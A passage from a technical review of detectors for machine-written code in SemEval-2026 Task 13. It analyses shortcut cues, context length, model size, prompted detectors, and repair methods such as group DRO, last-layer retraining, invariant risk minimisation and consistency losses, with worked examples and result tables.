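| CodeT5+ and syntax tree | 0.532 |
| UniXcoder in chunks, CodeT5+ and syntax tree | 0.602 |

Khamitov concludes that truncation discards useful information. The syntax-tree features are unlikely to explain the gain, since adding them to CodeT5+ lowered the score. But combining UniXcoder with CodeT5+ might have raised the score even without chunks. The table doesn't include a system with the same three kinds of feature but with UniXcoder limited to the first 512 tokens, which would show whether the chunks caused the gain. The gain over CodeT5+ alone is also only 0.047, and each score has a standard error of about 0.016.

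Other results suggest that a long context window is neither necessary nor sufficient. Ispas and Nisioi's encoders read at most 128 tokens from each of up to six chunks per program. Chunks had up to 900 characters, so the encoders probably didn't see every chunk in full, yet CodeBERT scored 0.737. Berdichevsky and colleagues gave all three Qwen models up to 8,192 tokens, but the smallest scored only 0.450.

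*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* varied the context window directly, but only on validation data. Macro-F1 was 94.6% with 64 tokens, 98.1% with 128, 99.0% with 256 and 99.3% with 512. More context evidently makes it easier to tell the classes apart in contest code. These scores can't show whether the additional tokens supply core features or more surface cues, because either would raise the scores.

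More context could even make a shortcut worse. If a human-written production file has comments and descriptive names throughout, a wider window lets in more of them, and a word-count detector becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The way a system combines chunks matters too. Suppose it flags a program whenever any chunk looks machine-written, and each chunk of human-written code does so with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of flagging a human-written program with k chunks is then

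1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.1, this is 10% for one chunk and 57% for eight. Real systems soften the rule. Ispas and Nisioi, for example, averaged the two highest chunk probabilities with a mean that leaves out the extremes.

Program length is a possible cue. In Task 13's training set, machine-written programs average 1,053 characters and human-written ones 600. A longer context window exposes more of this difference to the detector. Test programs are longer than either average and mostly human-written, so a detector that used length as a sign of machine authorship would mislabel many of them. In C++ and Java, however, the human-written programs are the longer ones, so this cue is unlikely to explain the failure of ModernBERT, which Khamitov trained on equal numbers of programs in all three languages.

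### A cleaner test of context and size

A fair test of context would change only the window. Researchers could fine-tune ModernBERT with windows of 256 and 4,096 tokens, on the same programs and with the same number of updates, using several random seeds. They would then divide the test programs into short ones, which fit into 256 tokens, and long ones, which don't. For the short programs, the wider window reveals no additional code. Any change in their scores must come from having trained on longer inputs, and subtracting it isolates the benefit of seeing more of the program:

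effect = [A_long(4,096) − A_long(256)] − [A_short(4,096) − A_short(256)]

Here A is the AUC within one domain, which does not depend on where the threshold is set. If A rose from 0.62 to 0.71 for long programs and from 0.65 to 0.68 for short ones, the effect would be 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06. Repeating the measurement after deleting comments and shortening names would show how much of the effect depends on those cues.

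The Qwen2.5-Coder family that Skurla and colleagues used is a good starting point for testing model size because it covers a wide range of sizes. Each size would need several seeds and its own learning rate, since a rate that suits a small model may erase much of what a large one has learned. The learning rates would need to be chosen without labelled test programs. Running both teams' recipes on every size would show whether the benefit of scale depends on the recipe.

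### Models that are only prompted

A prompted model answers a question about the code without training on the labelled programs, so it can't have learned that training set's cues. *AICD Bench* tested two such models from 2025 on a 5% sample of its data, prompting them either for a direct answer or for step-by-step reasoning first. The scores are macro-F1 in per cent.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
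|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.15 | 62.31 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.45 | 54.94 |

Reasoning lowered Gemma's score by 3.5 points on this task, although the paper states that it consistently improves performance. All four scores are above the roughly 50 that random flagging can reach. The best is 19 points above the strongest detector trained on the benchmark, a support vector machine that scored 43.05. Part of that gap may come from the change in class balance and score levels, because none of the trained detectors' thresholds were adjusted.

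A detector can still perform poorly when it isn't trained on labels. *AICD Bench* also tested Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no labelled examples and judges a text by the probability a language model assigns to its tokens. It scored 44.99, slightly below random guessing.

Prompted models avoid the collapse partly because their scores are not high to begin with. Berdichevsky and colleagues prompted four Qwen models, including the three they later fine-tuned. The models scored between 0.359 and 0.672 on validation data, and each model's test score differed from its validation score by less than 0.1. Qwen3-Next-80B, which uses only part of its parameters for each token, had the highest test score, 0.591.

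They also erred in the opposite direction from the fine-tuned encoders. On validation data, Qwen2.5-72B flagged only 3.5% of the machine-written programs and 0.4% of the human-written ones, so its flags were informative but rare. Fine-tuning raised its test score from 0.449 to 0.789, which counts against the idea that training on contest solutions always makes a detector less robust. Some of that gain may have come from the model answering "machine" more often.

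Prompted models can also rely on shortcuts, a problem examined by Tang and colleagues in 2023 and Yuan and colleagues in 2024. Worked examples in the prompt may contain a cue, just as a training set does. Even without examples, the model can use associations from its pre-training. If it treats thorough comments as a sign of machine authorship, it will misjudge a well-documented production file for the same reason a word-count detector would. The *AICD Bench* scores do not measure how often this happens. Edits that change one cue and leave the rest unchanged, like those in the 2026 study *Auditing Failure Attribution*, would test for this equally well in prompted detectors.

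### How far Khamitov's claim holds

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Khamitov's. Larger models and models with long context windows can still fail badly on new data after nearly perfect validation scores, but size can still matter. With Berdichevsky and colleagues' training recipe, the 32-billion-parameter model was far more robust than the 8-billion-parameter one, most plausibly because it had more useful pre-trained knowledge and kept it during fine-tuning. Skurla and colleagues' results show that developers cannot count on this benefit with a different recipe.

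It is not yet known whether a longer context window fixes the failure, because no team varied the window alone and measured the result on new languages and domains. A longer window should help when the classifier needs evidence from outside the part of the input it reads, such as when a security flaw in a function depends on the code that calls it. Most programs in Task 13 are too short for missing context to be the main problem.

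## What attempts at repair show about the cause

Repairing a classifier can help show why it failed. If changing one step of training makes it robust, that step probably contributed to the failure. This inference holds only if nothing else changed, and attempted repairs in code detection have usually changed several things at once.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which a small group of counterexamples barely affects. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

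θ̂ = argmin_θ max_g (average loss of θ on the training examples in group g)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, formed one group for each combination of label and suspected cue, such as entailment pairs that contain a negation word. Their algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. Each training step has three parts:

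1. Draw a group g and an example from it, and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η·ℓ), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Update the network with the example's gradient, multiplied by q_g.

Suppose η is 0.01 and one group's loss stays at 2.0 while another's stays at 0.1. If the groups start with equal weights, the first has 6.7 times the weight of the second after 100 draws from each.

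The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data, in per cent.

| Dataset | Limit on fitting the training data | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Strong penalty on weights | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
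| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on weights | 21.3 | 84.6 |

With standard settings, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. All the losses were then close to zero, so the new objective had almost nothing left to improve. The networks still failed on new examples from the rare group, which fits the earlier account of memorised exceptions.

Preventing memorisation was not enough either. Under a strong penalty, ordinary training classified only 40.4% of the rare group correctly even on CelebA's training data, where group DRO reached 93.4%. The large gains came from combining the two changes, so both the average loss and memorisation seem to contribute to the failure.

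A simpler repair is to draw equally often from every group. MultiNLI's smallest group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so this method uses each example in that group about 23 times as often as ordinary sampling would. Its worst-group accuracy came within six points of group DRO's on the image datasets, but on MultiNLI it was 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% that ordinary training reached in the same search over settings. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that the method overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

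Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, so someone must already have identified the cue. It also cannot protect a group with no training examples, such as the human-written production code in Task 13.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a cue may have failed to learn the core features, or it may have learned them but given them too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) devised a way to distinguish these cases. They train a network normally, discard its output layer, and pass held-out examples through the remaining layers. They then fit a logistic regression to the resulting vectors, using equal numbers of examples from each group.

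| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

These are again worst-group accuracies in per cent. The earlier layers are unchanged from ordinary training, so they must already have contained the information behind the gains. On MultiNLI, the new last layer achieves about three-quarters of group DRO's gain.

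The team also trained a network on bird pictures in which the background always matched the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the normal test pictures but 94.0% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. A network trained only on pictures with grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. But both networks were pretrained on ImageNet and could have learned to recognize birds there.

Experiments modelled on Shah and colleagues' stacked pictures avoid this problem because the networks started from random weights. When the top digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks scored 0% on pictures whose two halves disagreed. If the lower half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, a logistic regression could still classify it accurately from the network's internal vectors. With cars and trucks in the lower half, this worked well only if the top digit did not match the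 label in at least 1% of the training pictures. A network can therefore learn a feature without using it for its predictions, though it may hardly learn the feature at all if the shortcut always matches the label.

Sometimes the main problem is in the layers before the last one. On pictures whose shape and texture suggest different objects, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

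Khamitov's thesis uses a method that resembles Kirichenko and colleagues' but lacks the balanced data theirs depends on. Khamitov fine-tuned UniXcoder and CodeT5+ on contest programs, discarded their output layers and trained a linear support vector machine on the extracted vectors. The support vector machine was also trained on contest programs, so any cue that separates the classes there is as useful to it as it was to the old output layer.

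The results do not suggest that the separate classifier solved the problem. With tuned thresholds, it scored a macro-F1 of 0.516 on the labelled sample and 0.506 on the official test set using UniXcoder's vectors, and 0.555 and 0.533 using CodeT5+'s. Flagging programs at random at the right rate would score about 0.5. At the default threshold, boosted trees trained only on embeddings scored 0.273, well below the CodeBERT direct classifier.

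Researchers could apply the method properly by refitting the last layer of a contest-trained detector on a balanced set of production programs and testing it on other production programs. A large improvement would mean that the network already encodes evidence of authorship but its last layer weights it poorly. The 1,000 labelled test programs would be enough for a rough version of this test.

### Looking for features that work the same way everywhere

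Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, does not need a label for the cue. It needs training data from several sources, called environments, in which the cue is not equally reliable. Let Φ compute features from an input, let w be a classifier that uses them, and let R_e be the loss in environment e. IRM solves

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must also be the best classifier on top of Φ in each environment separately

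The Colored MNIST data described earlier show how this excludes a cue. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other, so its best log-odds weight is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the first and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the second. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both, so its best weight is 1.10 in both. No single weight on colour is best in both sets, so a classifier that has to be optimal in both must ignore colour. It could score at most 75%, but it would keep that score on the test set, where the correlation between colour and label is reversed.

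The condition is hard to enforce exactly in a neural network. A common approximation fixes w at 1 and penalises any environment in which changing w slightly would reduce the loss:

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

In Task 13, the three training languages could serve as environments for IRM. Machine-written programs are longer on average than human-written ones in Python but shorter in C++ and Java, so IRM should discourage a detector from using length. It would do little about a cue that is equally reliable in all three languages. Descriptive names could be such a cue, since every training program is a contest solution, and cues of this kind are the most likely to fail in production code. Khamitov suggests IRM only as future work.

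### Training on edited examples

Adding counterfactually edited examples to a dataset can directly remove the correlation between a word and the label. Suppose the word "horror" occurs in 70 negative and 30 positive film reviews. Editors reverse the sentiment of each review but have no reason to change the genre, so the edited versions add 70 positive and 30 negative reviews with the same word. The combined dataset has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews containing "horror", so the word no longer predicts the label.

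Kaushik and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on both versions did almost as well on each as classifiers trained on that version alone. This supports the view that the original classifiers failed because nothing in their training data discouraged relying on the cue. This explanation also fits the earlier improvements of BERT on HANS and of vulnerability detectors on pairs of flawed and repaired functions.

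In all these cases, the added training examples resembled the test examples, so the classifiers may have learned something about the edits as well as the task. Risse and Böhme's detectors, for example, benefited from training on edited functions only when the test used the same kind of edit.

Detectors of machine-written code face a more basic obstacle because renaming the variables in a human-written program doesn't change who wrote it, whereas an editor can turn a positive review into a negative one. Developers can instead make edits that preserve the label and train the detector to ignore them, or they can pair human and machine solutions to the same problem so that the program's subject doesn't help predict the label.

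### Hiding names and changing the loss

*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* uses edits that preserve the label. The system makes a second copy of each program in which every identifier becomes "ID", every string "STR" and every number "NUM". A third copy has fragments of ordinary text inserted at random. UniXcoder then learns from the loss

L = cross-entropy + λ · SymKL(p, q_masked) + (λ/2) · SymKL(p, q_mixed)

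where p, q_masked and q_mixed are its predictions for the three versions. SymKL combines the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, in both directions. If the detector gives "machine" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for the masked copy, the divergences are 0.23 and 0.31. They fall to zero when the predictions agree, so a detector that relied on names such as "result" would pay a penalty.

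The reported macro-F1 of 0.845 is the highest of the Task 13 results discussed here, but it is hard to say what produced it. Removing the consistency loss lowered the validation score only from 99.3% to 98.8%. The team expected a larger effect on new languages but did not measure it. The system also masks 15% of tokens at random, labels each input as clean code, mixed content or a fragment, and averages its predictions over the three versions. The team added the content labels and the inserted text because a third of the test programs are mixed content, so part of the improvement may come from knowing what the test data look like.

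The published test figures also contradict one another. The per-class figures imply that about half the test programs are machine-written, but the reported accuracy would require about 74%. Neither share matches the 22.3% in the organisers' labelled sample. At that share, the same recalls would give a precision of 0.53 for machine-written code, not the published 0.794. The score is therefore weak evidence for the method until someone reproduces it.

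Khamitov changed the loss in a different way, training ModernBERT to place programs by the same kind of author close together. Each batch contains eight programs from each class. For every program a, the method finds the most distant program of the same class, p*, and the nearest program of the other class, n*, and computes the triplet loss

L = max(0, 0.3 + d(a, p*) − d(a, n*))

where d is the distance between two programs' vectors. With distances of 0.9 and 0.7, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the nearest program of the other class is at least 0.3 farther away than the most distant one of the same class.

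Macro-F1 on the labelled sample rose from 0.243 to 0.486. Khamitov argues that the triplet loss prevents the network from exploiting the formatting habits of particular generators. The loss may discourage cues that only one generator has, because it pulls programs by different generators close together. But the network could still satisfy the loss by using indentation or comments if they separated all the machine-written contest programs from the human-written ones.

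The experiment can't settle the question, because the triplet version also had a tuned threshold, five passes over the data instead of three, and inputs of 512 tokens instead of 1,024. Random flagging could reach a score of 0.486, so the tuned threshold could account for the whole gain.

Creo, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *COODetect at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, leave the training objective aside and correct the scores instead. They combine lexical, structural and symbolic indicators of machine authorship and standardise the scores within each language:

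z = (score − mean score for the language) / standard deviation for the language

A score of 0.8 in a language with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes 1, while a score of 0.5 in a language with a mean of 0.3 and the same standard deviation becomes 2, so the second program is now more suspicious. The system also uses a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the scores as overlapping bell curves. The system reached a macro-F1 of 0.602, compared with 0.305 for the organisers' baseline.

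Standardising scores within each language needs no labels, and it helps if a new language raises or lowers all the scores together. It can do harm when the share of machine-written programs differs between languages, because it removes score differences that reflect that share. It also can't fix the ranking within a language if the classifier no longer scores machine-written programs above human-written ones.

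### Detectors that read the comments

Some teams avoided unreliable cues by withholding most of the program from the classifier. Khamitov's best detector extracts the comments, joins them into one text and turns it into a vector with a general-purpose language model not trained specifically on code. A linear support vector machine then classifies the vector. This detector scored 0.671 on the labelled sample and 0.638 on the official test set. Another version uses 23 statistics about layout, characters, words and comments, including a count of stock phrases such as "sure, here's". It scored 0.580 on the labelled sample.

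Yotkova and colleagues began with about 30 features and kept two, the share of lines that are comments and the share of verbs among the words in comments. A two-level decision tree with these features scored 0.656 on the official test set, and adding rules for spotting ordinary text raised this to 0.674. More flexible models did slightly worse with the same two features. A random forest scored 0.623 and a small neural network scored 0.603.

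A logistic regression on the two comment features and a measure of syntax errors near the end of the file scored 0.648 on validation data and 0.639 on test data, while Khamitov's CodeBERT scored 0.988 and 0.403. The simple classifier's score barely dropped, but it was not very accurate on either set. This suggests that much of the evidence behind near-perfect validation scores is of little use on the test data.

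Whether comment style is a core feature depends on which settings matter. Within Task 13 it arguably is one, because it remained useful with new languages, domains and generators. Khamitov attributes this to the wordy, instructional comments that language models write in every programming language.

But that habit can change with a prompt or a new model, and a user can delete the comments. Khamitov's detector would then receive an empty text for every program and classify them all the same way, so its macro-F1 on the labelled sample would be at most 0.437. Comments can also count as evidence for either class. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* shows a GPT-4 function that its detector classified as human-written, apparently because the detailed comments resembled a tutorial.

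Another cue in the same data is even more fragile. About 5,000 of the 500,000 training programs begin with the name of the programming language alone on a line, left over from chatbot formatting. Yotkova and colleagues found that labeling these programs machine-written and all others human raised macro-F1 by 0.05 over labeling every program human. Ispas and Nisioi treated similar formatting remnants as leakage and deleted them. Both choices are reasonable, since the remnants reveal a machine author but disappear when someone copies only the code.

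*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that the task determines which features are relevant, so the background of a bird picture would be the right evidence for classifying habitats. Similarly, the tone of a program's comments is legitimate evidence if a teacher wants to spot code pasted unchanged from a chatbot, but it is a surface cue, and probably a short-lived one, if the question is who worked out the program. Researchers could measure how quickly the cue loses its value by training on programs from older generators and testing on programs from newer ones, with and without an instruction to leave out comments.

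### Well-tuned ordinary training as a control

A repair should do better than ordinary training that has been tuned as carefully. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) made this comparison for methods meant to help image classifiers generalise to new domains, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched most of them.

Later work on spurious correlations suggests the same about the features that networks learn. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a follow-up study by Izmailov and colleagues, which found that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as group DRO. They also cite Idrissi and colleagues, who found that simply discarding or reweighting data can compete with complicated methods if researchers tune it carefully.

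Group DRO still outperformed ordinary training on MultiNLI after a search over settings for both methods, with a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% against 66.4%. Unlike ordinary training, group DRO uses information about which examples contradict a known cue. Methods for generalizing to new domains typically have access only to the source of each example.

The Task 13 systems provide some evidence from 2026. The scores are macro-F1 on the test data.

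| System | How it learns | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* | Cross-entropy with consistency losses | 0.845 (figures inconsistent) |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues, 72 billion parameters | Cross-entropy | 0.789 |
| Ispas and Nisioi, CodeBERT | Cross-entropy with random edits | 0.737 |
| Yotkova and colleagues | Small decision tree with rules | 0.674 |
| Khamitov, comments only | Linear support vector machine | 0.638 |
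| Creo and colleagues | Indicators with standardised scores | 0.602 |

Two of the three best systems use the ordinary loss, and so does Skurla and colleagues' Gemma detector, which scored 0.698. A large improvement over the baseline evidently doesn't require a special objective. But the table doesn't show that special objectives are useless, because the systems also differ in model, data balancing and thresholds. Testing that would require training the UCSC-NLP system with and without its consistency losses, keeping everything else the same, and scoring several runs of each on the test data.

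Several of these systems were trained on balanced data. Berdichevsky and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, training on the original mix, which is more than 90% Python, gave lower test scores. But balancing alone is not enough, because Khamitov's ModernBERT was also trained on balanced data and scored 0.243.

### Choosing a model without favouring the shortcut

Even a good repair can fail if developers select the wrong version of the model. In the 95%/85% example, ordinary validation puts the cue rule ten points ahead of the core rule. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, weight each example by

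u(y, v) = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v)

where y is the label and v the value of the cue. In the example, programs on which the cue is right get a weight of 0.53, and the rest get a weight of 10. On the weighted validation data, the cue rule is right only 50% of the time and the core rule 85%, so the ranking reverses.

The method also penalises a network if its internal features have different distributions for different values of the cue. To select a model, Makar and colleagues reject every candidate that shows a statistically significant difference on validation data, then take the best performer among the rest. The test may miss the difference if the validation set is small, so some models that rely on the cue could still pass. As with group DRO, the developer has to know the cue and have labels for it.

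Without such labels, it is hard to decide how long to train. If longer training raises validation scores but lowers test scores, as Berdichevsky and colleagues observed, choosing the checkpoint with the best validation score from a long run would tend to produce a less robust model. Teney and colleagues saw the same pattern when they retrained tumour classifiers.

But a higher validation score sometimes does go with a higher test score. The 32-billion-parameter model that Berdichevsky and colleagues entered in the competition scored 0.989 on validation data and 0.730 on the test set, while the checkpoint they chose afterwards scored 0.994 and 0.760. Perhaps early training mostly teaches the model how to do the task, and its reliance on contest code becomes harmful only later. Two checkpoints are too few to confirm this.

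Developers can also select models on data from outside the training source. The main options rest on different assumptions:

| Data for selection | What the developer needs | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training source | Nothing further | Models rank the same way on the new data |
| A training domain or language left out in turn | Several labelled sources | The new data differ from the training sources roughly as those sources differ from one another |
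| Labelled examples from the target | Some labels from the target | The sample represents the target, and the developer does not reuse it too often |

Ispas and Nisioi left out one language at a time, and their system placed sixth among 81 teams. It is unclear how much this procedure contributed, partly because they also removed comments from a random 10% of the training programs and masked strings and numbers in 15%. With Task 13's training data, the procedure can simulate a new language but not a new domain.

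Selecting a model on labelled target data avoids this problem but makes it easy to overestimate the model's performance. Suppose a developer compares ten equally good detectors on 1,000 programs, and their macro-F1 scores have independent errors with a standard error of 0.016. On average, the highest score will be about 0.025 too high. The bias is smaller in practice because all the detectors are tested on the same programs, but it can grow when the developer also tries hundreds of thresholds. Scoring the chosen model on labelled programs not used in the selection removes the bias.

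Selecting on target labels is also a less demanding test of a repair than it may seem. Kirichenko and colleagues note that almost all methods against spurious correlations tune their settings on group-labelled data, even those that train without group labels. They recommend also training the model on such data, since retraining the last layer takes only a small balanced set. A developer with a few hundred labelled production programs could do the same, keeping some aside for the final score.
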